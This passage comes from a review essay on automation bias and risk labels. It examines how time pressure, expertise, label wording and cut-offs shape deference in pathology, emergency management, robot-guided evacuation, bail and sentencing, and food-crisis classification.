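Workload is the other condition that reviewers commonly blame for automation bias. Romeo and Conti report that complex tasks and mental overload increase it. They draw on Lyell and Coiera's account, in which the difficulty of verifying the output matters most. The officer can open the log and compare "moderate" with a phone message in a few seconds, but working out whether the model has mishandled snowmelt upstream might take her the rest of the shift.

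### Does time pressure make people defer?

In the aircraft experiments, participants switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the adviser was an AI. This increase cannot be attributed to the shorter time limit alone, because a feature was also hidden in those rounds, which gave participants better reason to take advice. The harder rounds also always came last.

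Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure separately. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real detection model, very accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

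The researchers then checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on, because a common DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI help (about 7%), the participant's unaided estimate had been on the correct side, but their final estimate was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. In 29 others, the AI's advice corrected a mistake. As in the West Point study, the 7% is a share of all judgments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk after wrong advice must have been higher.

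This happened equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 judgments each. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But each average comes from 19 widely scattered cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that the countdown increased anchoring is stronger. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the participant's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A second measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Participants moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better.

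Part of this movement may have had nothing to do with the AI. Nobody judged the images a second time without the AI's help, and experts often disagree with one another about tumour percentages, so a second look after two weeks would probably have changed some answers anyway. This problem particularly affects the second measure of reliance, which ignores the direction of the change. If a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 50% and she then says 20%, her reliance score is 0.25, even though she moved away from the advice.

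Greater reliance under pressure may also have been sensible. The countdown raised participants' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. When time pressure makes people's own judgment worse but doesn't affect the machine's, they should give the machine's advice more weight. Evidence that pressure increases bias would have to show that people give the advice more weight than their own loss of accuracy justifies.

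Results from other experiments conflict, and some of the conflict may come from whether people see the machine's advice before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, describes one experiment in which participants saw the AI's recommendation at the start and another in which they first decided alone. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were less likely to depart from it. People who had already decided were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time. In both experiments, time pressure seems to have made people more likely to keep the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

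The pathology result fits this idea reasonably well. The participants had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, but in the second session they could see the AI's figure as they judged the image. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) fits it less well, since over-reliance rose slightly under time pressure even when advice came after a first answer. The paper cautions that this result probably depends on how rushed people were at each step. It also found that, under pressure, showing the advice first produced faster decisions with similar accuracy, which is an advantage in an emergency.

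The evidence on high stakes, another kind of pressure, is weaker still. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but did not rely on an AI significantly more or less appropriately than others. They showed some tendency to defer more to wrong advice. In general, participants who took longer were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, but they also rejected more correct advice. Extra time seemed to protect less against wrong advice when the stakes were higher.

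Haste plausibly makes people less likely to abandon their first answer, whether it is their own or a system's. Pressure does not reliably increase deference to machines. But in most control rooms the label appears before anyone has formed a view, so haste would tend to favour the label. An officer who had already heard from the farmer when "moderate" appeared might be just as slow to give up her own view, even if the label was right.

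## Experiments with emergency workers and in simulated emergencies

Hardly any experiments have given practising emergency managers a wrong machine output and counted how many followed it despite better evidence. Researchers have tested emergency managers and have staged emergencies with a faulty machine, but usually in separate experiments. A trial with emergency dispatchers comes closest.

### Are experienced responders harder to mislead?

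Paulus (2023), in *Bias and debiasing in data-driven crisis decision-making*, tested whether experience protects agency staff from misleading information. The online experiments took place in spring 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, with 460 members of the public, 50 government and non-profit workers and 21 crisis experts. Paulus recruited the public and the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and the workers needed no background in emergencies. The experts answered a call on Twitter and LinkedIn. Only they came from humanitarian response, and they had almost 11 years' experience on average.

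In one task, participants chose between two responses to the pandemic, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. The wording described the results either as lives saved or as lives lost. In another task, they decided whether to help a company test an AI system for assessing crises, and then picked which of ten articles about such systems to read, five in favour and five against. To test anchoring, Paulus showed them a figure of either $60,000 or $58 million and asked them to estimate the average amount the United Nations had allocated to each country for Covid-19.

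| | Public | Government and non-profit workers | Crisis experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the certain option, "lives saved" | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Chose the certain option, "lives lost" | 64% | 48% | 22% |
| Articles picked that supported their decision | 1.75 | 1.78 | 1.38 |
| Articles picked that opposed it | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| Mean estimate after the high figure | $87.7m | $86.1m | $18.0m |
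| Mean estimate after the low figure | $30.3m | $11.4m | $11.4m |

Paulus concludes that the experts were the least biased group, but the results support this only weakly. Changing the wording shifted the experts' choices by 53 percentage points and the public's by about 20. Because only nine experts were in the "lives lost" condition, this difference doesn't show that experts are more easily swayed, but it is no evidence that they are less so. The conclusion rests on a regression whose group term measures how often each group chose the certain option overall. To show that the wording affected experts less, the regression would have needed an interaction term for group and wording.

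The experts also picked slightly more articles that opposed their decision than supported it. Both that difference and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

In the anchoring task, the figure participants had seen significantly affected all three groups. Paulus found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.74), although the gap between the experts' two averages was much smaller than the public's, which could suggest that experts resist anchoring. With 19 experts, the analysis could have detected only a very large difference. It is also unclear how much of the movement was a mistake, because the two figures were the smallest and largest amounts that the United Nations had actually allocated to a country. Unlike a random number from a wheel of fortune, the $58 million figure gave participants who took it for a real allocation some reason to raise their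 estimates.

No machine gave advice in any of these tasks. Automation bias came up only when Paulus tested for a "bias blind spot", the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people. Participants read short descriptions of eight biases, including automation bias, and rated how strongly each affected their own decisions and those of others. All three groups rated themselves as less biased than others overall. The experts also rated automation bias specifically as significantly stronger in others than in themselves.

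Paulus cites earlier research in which experienced crisis managers were sensitive to framing. A larger sample than the 21 experts comes from a national survey that asked 316 county emergency managers in the United States about imaginary floods. Some had to choose between losing 75 of 100 threatened houses for certain and taking a 75% chance of losing all 100. Of these managers, 89% took the gamble. When the same outcomes were described in terms of houses saved, 42% did.

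The survey is also relevant to how forecasts should be displayed on a screen. When a forecast gave the chance of a destructive flood as "1 out of 10", 68% of managers said they would probably activate a costly emergency plan, compared with 43% when it gave the probability as 0.1. The format made this difference even though the managers routinely worked with forecasts.

Neighbouring counties' decisions mattered even more. Given the same forecast of a likely flood, 51% of managers were "very likely" to activate the plan if neighbouring counties had done so, compared with 14% if they had decided against it. Following neighbours can be sensible, because they may know something the manager doesn't. But if they relied on the same faulty forecast, following them could make institutions hold to it more firmly without anyone checking it again.

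The managers' answers about blame fit the idea that people are especially reluctant to downgrade a "high" rating. Of those who imagined failing to prepare for a flood that then came, 27% were extremely concerned about their jobs, compared with 3% of those who imagined preparing for a flood that never came. This fear could protect against some automation bias, since a manager who dreads a missed flood has a motive to question a wrong "moderate" rating, though much less reason to question a wrong "high" one. The survey could not test either case, because the decisions were hypothetical and managers were not shown a wrong forecast alongside better evidence.

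### An epidemic exercise with faulty data

In January 2020, Paulus, Fathi and colleagues ran an exercise in The Hague which suggests that noticing a fault in the evidence is not enough to correct it (*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, 2022). Of the 24 participants, 21 were experienced analysts or decision-makers from organisations such as the Red Cross and MapAction, and three were students. They formed three teams, each responsible for a fictional country with an epidemic modelled on the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

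The analysts in each team had two and a half hours to prepare maps and tables from data on their laptops. The researchers had split the case counts for the worst-hit district, so that each analyst's file covered only one month there. In the country of Noruwi, that district had 310 cases, with 5, 20, 125 and 160 in successive months. Anyone who merged the files would have seen that it had the most cases of the country's 14 districts. It would have ranked fifth in the file with 160 cases and last in the file with 5. The researchers also gave the number of hospital beds to only one analyst in each team.

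All three teams noticed that their case counts differed. One analyst suggested uploading the files so he could merge them, and one team warned the others about the problem. But no team produced a merged count. Instead, one member's incomplete file went into a shared folder and the rest of the team worked from it. No team noticed the missing bed numbers.

The decision-makers then joined and had an hour to decide where to place treatment centres. They asked good questions about the data, and analysts told them that it was not very clean and team members had held different files. Nobody fixed it. One decision-maker remarked that "you have to make decisions on very little data" and added that indecision kills. The decision-makers used the faulty numbers even though they had heard the analysts' doubts, whereas the doubts behind many risk labels do not reach the people in charge.

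Paulus and colleagues blame time pressure and a wish for harmony within the teams. Time pressure probably explains what the teams did in the last half hour better than what they did in the first. Early on, when they still had about two hours, the teams discussed merging the files but then turned to other work. When one analyst said that the data quality was questionable, they had 20 minutes left and still had to prepare a presentation. It may matter that nobody was specifically assigned to merge the files.

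After the exercise, participants chose from one-sentence summaries of ten new datasets, five supporting their choice of priority district and five opposing it. The 17 people in the analysis picked an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones, a significant difference. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports a decision already made, and argue that it led participants to hold on to conclusions drawn from bad data.

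Participants did prefer the supporting datasets, but there are other possible explanations. One of the supporting summaries reported many infected health workers in the chosen district, and anyone about to open a treatment centre there would want to know more about those infections, whether or not they doubted the choice. The participants never received the datasets, so nobody knows whether the opposing ones would have changed their minds. Every team had also worked from faulty data, so the exercise cannot show that the faults made people defend their decisions more stubbornly than good data would have.

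The exercise involved no machine advice, but it is a useful comparison for automation bias. The teams had evidence against a number from a colleague's spreadsheet, discussed that evidence and used the number anyway. If a control room does the same with a model's output, the model's authority may not be the reason.

Paulus also studied the humanitarian response to the war in Yemen, using 25 interviews and 47 documents. The study identifies political pressure, limits on access, the choice of topics and sampling as sources of distortion in the data that agencies share. It also describes how the distortion can reinforce itself, because field offices and headquarters depend on each other's data and decisions. An agency might, for example, be able to survey only the districts its staff can reach. Headquarters would then send aid to the needs that appear in the survey, the aid would bring more staff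 to those districts, and the next survey would cover them even better. Interviews and documents are good evidence that such loops exist in a real crisis, but they cannot establish how far off the numbers were, which the organisers of an exercise know in advance.

### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested deference to a machine in a convincing emergency in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, though the participants were not emergency workers. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers were mostly college students and did not know the study's real purpose. Each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

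While each volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Volunteers could also leave the way they had come in, which was marked with exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly.

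The researchers tried variations of the experiment on another 16 people. An experimenter told some of them before the emergency that the robot had broken down, while for others the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that of the 42 volunteers across both groups, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everybody in the main experiment followed the robot, 11 of the 16 in the variations must have done so.

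The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be a fluke. If all 13 people who saw the robot fail then followed it, the true rate could still be as high as 100% and is unlikely to be much below 80%. A more serious problem is that following the robot in the main experiment was not clearly a mistake. It pointed to an exit, and a person might reasonably expect a machine built for evacuations to be better at finding exits than conference rooms. The dark room is a better test of automation bias because the evidence against the robot was in plain view. Some people obeyed even then, but Georgia Tech reports that participants finally began to question the robot when it made such obvious errors, and very few people faced them.

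In an on-screen navigation task from the same laboratory, by contrast, participants had lost a significant amount of trust after a single failure (Robinette and Wagner, 2015, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*). *The Development of Overtrust*, by other researchers, suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. This is plausible, but in the smoke experiment the robot was also physically present, and the volunteers had already followed it once at a researcher's request.

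There is almost no independent replication. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner knew of only one other team that had tested a physical robot on people in a simulated evacuation, and its robot influenced about 12% of them. That test did not repeat the Georgia Tech design, so it is not a failed replication, but it is a reason not to assume that people in an emergency will follow any robot. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues used a later physical evacuation with 14 participants to predict how people move.

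Other people seem to have a large effect on whether evacuees follow a robot. The volunteers at Georgia Tech had only the robot for guidance, whereas most real evacuations involve a crowd. Nayyar (2023) reports in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that people in simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that a robot could persuade some people to follow it instead of the crowd by explaining itself.

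A 2023 virtual-reality experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, deals with some of the weaknesses of the original. It puts participants in a simulated university building during a shooting. A robot makes two navigation errors before the shooting and later tries to lead them past nearby exits towards the gunman. Participants have already practised walking around on their own, so they know they don't have to follow it. In one condition the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants behave much like those in the earlier physical experiments, but they give no figures. Wagner worked on both projects, so this is not independent confirmation either.

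Even a solid result about evacuees would apply only partly to duty officers in a flood centre. An evacuee in a smoky corridor has seconds to decide and nobody to ask. A duty officer usually has a log, a telephone and some training in what the system gets wrong, but she also has a rulebook and a supervisor, which may make her less free to overrule the system.

### What officials say they would adopt

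Zhong and Xu, writing in *Risk Analysis*, tested 322 Chinese emergency officials, a far larger professional sample than the epidemic exercise had. They varied whether an AI's recommendation matched the way officials reason and whether it showed emotional empathy. Matching their reasoning had a strong effect on whether officials would adopt the recommendation, and empathy had a weaker one. Zhong and Xu argue that officials want a rationale they can defend if the decision goes badly, which fits the view that people follow a system partly to protect themselves from blame.

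The experiment measures willingness to adopt advice, which, like an acceptance rate, cannot by itself show over-reliance. A recommendation can match an official's reasoning and still be wrong. Such errors may be the hardest to catch, since the official would have made the same mistake alone. To test this, researchers would have to vary both whether the advice was correct and whether it matched the official's reasoning.

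In the experiments reported in *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI*, members of the public trusted warnings from the government more than warnings from an AI. When the two conflicted, people tended to follow the more severe warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If officials react similarly, a model's mistaken "low" rating would do less harm when another agency had issued a higher warning.

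Emergency managers mostly express caution about AI. In the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, American managers worried about bias and about systems whose reasoning they could not inspect, and they insisted that AI should supplement human judgment when lives are at stake. They may well act on this caution, but their statements are weak evidence of how they would respond to a wrong label on a screen, because the crisis experts in Paulus's survey thought automation bias mainly affected other people.

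## Tests of what a risk label adds to the score beneath it

If the flood centre had set its cut-off at 55, the duty officer would have seen "high" instead of "moderate" for the same river, the same farmer's call and the same score of 58. Any difference in what she did would be due to the label. Emergency agencies can rarely make this comparison, because they may see only a few valleys score near a cut-off in a year and may not keep the scores.

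American courts are a better place to test what a label adds to the score. Many of them use a scoring form to estimate whether a defendant will offend again or miss a hearing, and they keep the points, or at least the answers that produced them. The cut-offs between risk labels are sharp, and many defendants fall close to them. The files show what the judge decided and often whether the defendant committed another crime.

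Some of what researchers find in courts should carry over to emergencies. A Kentucky judge setting bail hears a label over the telephone instead of a score and decides within a few minutes, much like an emergency officer on a night shift. If judges who are free to disagree with a label still treat nearly identical cases differently on either side of a cut-off, emergency managers plausibly do so too. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. A judge's evidence seldom changes by the hour, as it can in an emergency. An unnecessary evacuation is also easier to recognise than an unnecessary detention, because people can see that the valley stayed dry but can't tell how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

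### One score in several wordings

In *Risk assessment communication difficulties* (2018), Krauss, Cook and Klapatch staged a hearing on whether to commit a man as a "sexually violent predator", a legal status that allows a state to confine people after their prison sentence. Mock jurors heard an expert describe his risk on the Static-99R, a scoring form for sex offenders. The researchers varied the risk across four levels and expressed it as either a verbal category or a number. Jurors who heard a category were more likely to commit the man when the level was higher, but verdicts did not follow the level of risk among jurors who heard a number.

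The jurors also treated the four levels as roughly two, "low" and "high". If users of a warning scale do the same, they have to read "moderate" as one or the other, and the scale's designers may not know which.

Jorge Varela and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 among 211 people called for jury duty, according to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*. Participants read about an offender who had scored either 1 or 6 on the Static-99R. One group read that his risk category was "Low" (for a score of 1) or "High" (for a score of 6). A second read that 9.4% or 31.2% of men with his score had been rearrested for a sexual offence within five years. A third read that his reoffending rate was three quarters of, or 2.91 times, the typical sex offender's.

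Participants rated the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer only when they read the labels. When they read percentages, they rated the two almost the same, although one risk was more than three times the other. The ratios confused many participants. Almost 80% of those who read that the man's rate was three quarters of the typical one said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

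The two men differed in risk, and only the participants who saw labels clearly noticed. But the label "High" also raised ratings of the high scorer in a group that already greatly overestimated the danger, since 95% of all participants expected the man to commit another sexual offence within five years. Someone who doesn't know whether 31% is a lot may take "High" as the answer. Palo Alto University notes that such a label can implicitly recommend a course of action.

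Numbers did not prevent overestimation in another experiment either. Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, gave 103 former jurors an expert's testimony that presented a defendant's risk of violence as numbers, ranked categories or a description of how to manage the risk. Jurors who heard numbers gave the lowest ratings, but average estimates still ranged from about 40% to 62%, when the expert had put the risk at 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. In a second study, the researchers tried ways of explaining the numbers to 199 people, mostly undergraduates. These participants overestimated slightly less than the former jurors had, but the difference may be due to the change in audience rather than the explanations.

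An older experiment with professionals seems to contradict the juror studies. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008), in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?*, tested 60 forensic clinicians, who disagreed about what terms such as "high risk" meant. Adding such terms to numerical probabilities did not change the clinicians' hypothetical decisions.

The findings probably conflict less than they appear to. The juror studies replaced a probability with a label, whereas Hilton and colleagues showed both. A clinician who already knows that the risk is 31% learns little from a word whose meaning her colleagues dispute. Clinicians also work with risk estimates, while most jurors have no standard for judging them. The studies differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot show whether the clinicians ignored the labels because they had the numbers or because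 they understood the numbers. With only 60 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

Under either explanation, the duty officer is vulnerable to the label's influence. She sees "moderate" without the 58, just as the jurors in the label groups saw a category without a probability. Showing her the score might help, but the juror studies suggest that she would also need to know what happened on past nights when the score was 58.

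Hilton and colleagues also found that the clinicians changed their verbal estimates for one group of violent offenders when they compared it with another group, a problem that numbers could reduce. A forecaster who assigns labels by judgment could similarly call the same valley "moderate" when its neighbours face disaster and "high" on a quiet night.

### Flood risks on a grid

Emergency planners often place risks on a grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Each row or column is a category, so the grid labels two scores at once. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested these grids on a total of 2,699 members of the British public in two randomised experiments about imaginary floods.

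The experiments followed the design of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, in which each step up in likelihood means a probability about five times greater. The usual numbering from 1 to 5 doesn't show this. A rise of two steps multiplies the probability by about 25, and a rise from 1 to 5 multiplies it by about 625. Participants compared risks in 18 questions, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced the likelihood of flooding more.

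In the first experiment, people who saw the standard grid got an average of 7.6 questions right, compared with 7.2 for people who read a short text instead, a difference that was not significant. The second experiment tested a change in the numbering. Participants averaged 7.6 correct answers when the categories were numbered 1 to 5, and 10.4 when they were numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone had read that each step meant a fivefold increase, so the second group had no extra information about the scale. That group still did better when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer by reading the new numbers off the grid.

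These results measure comprehension, and the participants were not emergency managers. Still, 10.4 out of 18 is a poor score for a tool meant to help people set priorities at a glance.

Many grids also group their cells by colour, which creates another set of labels. The Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at Cambridge, reports that people in its studies preferred changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most, although the evidence is preliminary. The bias could misdirect flood spending. In the three-district example, "moderate" ran from 0.20 to 0.40. Cutting one district's risk from 0.41 to 0.39 would change its colour, but cutting another's from 0.39 to 0.21 would not. If a flood costs 4 in each district, the first project saves an expected 0.08 and the second 0.72.

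### How to measure a jump at a cut-off

Unlike experiments with imaginary cases, court records can show how professionals act when the consequences are real, provided that researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the risk itself. People labelled "high" are usually riskier than people labelled "moderate", so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix the two effects.

Regression discontinuity is a method that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off to isolate the effect of the category. Suppose a flood centre had stored thousands of scores, with the cut-off for "high" at 60, and found the following pattern:

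| Score | 56 | 57 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of districts evacuated | 20% | 22% | 24% | 26% | 43% | 45% | 47% | 49% |

On average, officials evacuated 23% of the "moderate" districts in the table and 46% of the "high" ones, a difference of 23 percentage points. But within each category, the evacuation rate rises by 2 percentage points with each one-point increase in the score. If that trend had continued, officials would have evacuated 28% of districts at the cut-off score of 60. They evacuated 43%, so 15 of the 23 points come from a jump at the cut-off, and the other 8 reflect the higher risk.

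The method assumes that nothing else changes at 60. If assessors raise districts they favour from 59 to 60, the districts on either side of the cut-off will differ in more than their label. Researchers therefore look for bunching of scores at the cut-off and check whether other characteristics of the cases also jump there. Even if these checks find no problem, the result applies only to cases near the cut-off, and it combines the effects of everything that officials attach to the category. If "high" brings both a red symbol and an instruction to evacuate, the 15 points could come from either.

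### Bail in Kentucky

Albright could separate the effect of the labels from that of the recommendations because Kentucky introduced them at different times. The state's scoring form gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Scores up to 5 were "low", 6 to 13 were "moderate" and 14 or more were "high". In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated "low" or "moderate", but did not change the scores or labels. It made no recommendation for those rated "high". Albright studied about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013 and reconstructed the scores from the defendants' records.

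After the law took effect, defendants just below the "high" line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points. The label and a difference in criminal records contributed to both gaps. About 60% of defendants just above the line had a previous felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below it. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

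There is a complication. The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. If some judges had been setting bail without it, the earlier jump understates the label's effect, and the subtraction credits part of that effect to the recommendation. Albright estimates how often this happened from the line between "low" and "moderate", where the recommendation was the same on both sides:

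| Cut-off and period | What changes at the cut-off | Jump in the share avoiding money bail |
|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate, before the law | Label, where judges heard it | 7.9 points |
| Low/moderate, after the law | Label | 9.9 points |
| Moderate/high, before the law | Label, where judges heard it, and criminal records | 6.5 points |
| Moderate/high, after the law | Label, criminal records and recommendation | 12.7 points |

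Before the law, judges appear to have heard the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9 divided by 9.9). With this correction, the recommendation's own effect is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. About 16% of defendants just above the "high" line avoided money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

The true uncertainty is wider than that range because the range allows for judges who had not heard the label but not for chance. The records before the law cover less than three months, so both of the earlier jumps are imprecise.

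The 9.9-point jump is the best evidence here for the effect of a label alone, and it is at least as large as the effect of the recommendation. However, the share of defendants avoiding money bail fell steadily as scores rose from 0 to 5, then stayed roughly flat from 6 to 13. The analysis therefore has to distinguish a jump from a change in slope at the same point, with only six possible scores on one side.

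Judges treated a defendant with 6 points much like one with 13. Albright suggests that judges could recognise the safest defendants from their short records but could not easily rank the others during a brief call. If so, the label hid differences that judges could have seen in the score.

Albright also looked beyond the cut-offs by comparing changes among "low" and "moderate" defendants with changes among "high" ones. The law raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. The most persuasive result is for people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needed a label to see that they were low-risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

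This fits Albright's argument that a recommendation reduces the blame for a lenient mistake. But it also fits the simpler explanation that judges learned what the legislature wanted and some deferred to it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare judges who faced different amounts of public criticism for the same mistake.

The legislature was certainly asking judges to change their practice. It recommended no money bail for about 90% of defendants, but judges had been releasing only 32% on those terms. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have covered only scores below 4, but it covered all scores below 14.

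Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They could easily override the recommendation, since they only had to give the officer a reason such as "flight risk". About 46% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail after the law, but about 31% of such defendants would probably have avoided it anyway. The rate at which judges accepted the recommendation was therefore about three times its effect, which was about 15 percentage points.

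In another version of the paper, Albright also found that judges differed in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the policy widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a scoring form that Virginia's courts adopted in 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. The state set the cut-off to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which meant probation or a shorter jail stay instead of the usual sentence. This tick was both the risk label and the recommendation. Judges could find the exact score by turning the pages.

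Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Stevenson and Doleac's later *Online Appendix* (2023) puts the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months, but the margin of error runs from almost nothing to more than three months.

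The jump at the cut-off does not seem to come from scores being nudged across it. Nudging is hard to detect from bunching in these data, because many answers on the form add points in multiples of three and the scores cluster at certain values anyway. Stevenson and Doleac therefore mainly checked whether defendants' age, sex, race, offence or recent convictions changed abruptly at the cut-off, and found that they did not.

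Judges followed the recommendation for a lighter punishment in only 44% of cases. They were especially likely to be lenient with young defendants, whose age added heavily to their risk scores. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in jail or prison added only 9. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

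These overrides were not necessarily errors. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy, which is a separate question from whether they will reoffend. Emergency managers also have aims that a risk score leaves out, such as keeping a hospital open, so a high override rate does not by itself show algorithm aversion.

Other departures are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among defendants with the same risk score, judge and sentence recommended by the ordinary guidelines, Black defendants received sentences roughly 12% longer. People who are free to override a tool can correct its mistakes, but they can also act on their own biases.

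The form predicted reoffending only weakly. A randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A more complex model that the researchers built with extra data reached only 59%. In the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable improvement in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration.

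Incarceration did not fall, which is surprising because the box could only recommend a lighter punishment. If judges had become more lenient with defendants who had a tick and treated everyone else as before, fewer people would have gone to jail. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that judges also responded to a missing tick by becoming harsher. Using estimated scores, they find that sentences fell by about 7% for the lowest-risk fifth of defendants and rose by about 10% for the highest-risk fifth.

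The same thing seems to have happened in reverse with a separate form for sex offenders. A high score on that form allowed judges to go further above the usual sentencing range, and defendants just past the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. Yet after the state introduced the form, average sentences for rape fell by about 24%, the opposite of what the state had intended. That estimate comes from a fairly small group of cases. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score let judges be lenient with less risk of blame.

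A flood centre that flags only "high" valleys could have the same problem. Officials might take a missing flag as reassurance and send fewer patrols to unflagged valleys than they did before the system existed. The jump in patrols at the cut-off would look the same whether flagged valleys had gained patrols or unflagged ones had lost them. To tell which had happened, the centre would need records of where it sent patrols before anyone saw a label.

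## Food-crisis phases, forecast triggers and the allocation of aid

In a food crisis, one label can apply to a district of a million people, whereas a court's risk label applies to one defendant. Most food-crisis labels come from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale introduced in 2004 that lets aid agencies and governments compare hunger between places. Its five phases are 1 ("None/Minimal"), 2 ("Stressed"), 3 ("Crisis"), 4 ("Emergency") and 5 ("Catastrophe" or "Famine"). *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scale guides about six billion dollars of aid a year. UN hunger reports and funding appeals repeat IPC figures, and lawyers have submitted them to the International Court of Justice.

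As with the U.S. Drought Monitor, people rather than an algorithm assign the IPC's labels, but they must apply fixed cut-offs, and officials elsewhere act on the result. The IPC also has records for thousands of districts, more than any flood centre has.

### How a district gets its phase

The process starts with household surveys. The Household Hunger Scale uses questions about whether a family has run out of food in the past month to give a score from 0 to 6. Under the IPC's technical manual, a score of 2 or 3 indicates Phase 3, a score of 4 indicates Phase 4, and a score of 5 or 6 indicates Phase 5. Other indicators count the kinds of food a family eats or record how it copes, such as by eating the seed it had kept for planting.

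These indicators often suggest different phases. A working group of analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities typically meets for a week to weigh them alongside food prices, rainfall and fighting. The group can overrule an indicator. In Tete, Mozambique, in 2016, 44% of households had a "poor" food consumption score, which by itself suggested Phase 4. The analysts pointed out that the traditional lean-season diet, only cereals and vegetables every day, would score "poor". Fewer than 10% of households had resorted to emergency measures, and the group settled on Phase 3.

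The analysts then agree on the share of people in each phase, usually to the nearest 5%. The district gets the most severe phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one. Two imaginary districts show how this works:

| | District D | District E |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Phase 1 | 40% | 45% |
| Phase 2 | 35% | 40% |
| Phase 3 | 15% | 10% |
| Phase 4 | 10% | 5% |
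| Phase 3 or worse | 25% | 15% |
| Label | Crisis | Stressed |
| People in Phase 3 or worse | 25,000 | 150,000 |

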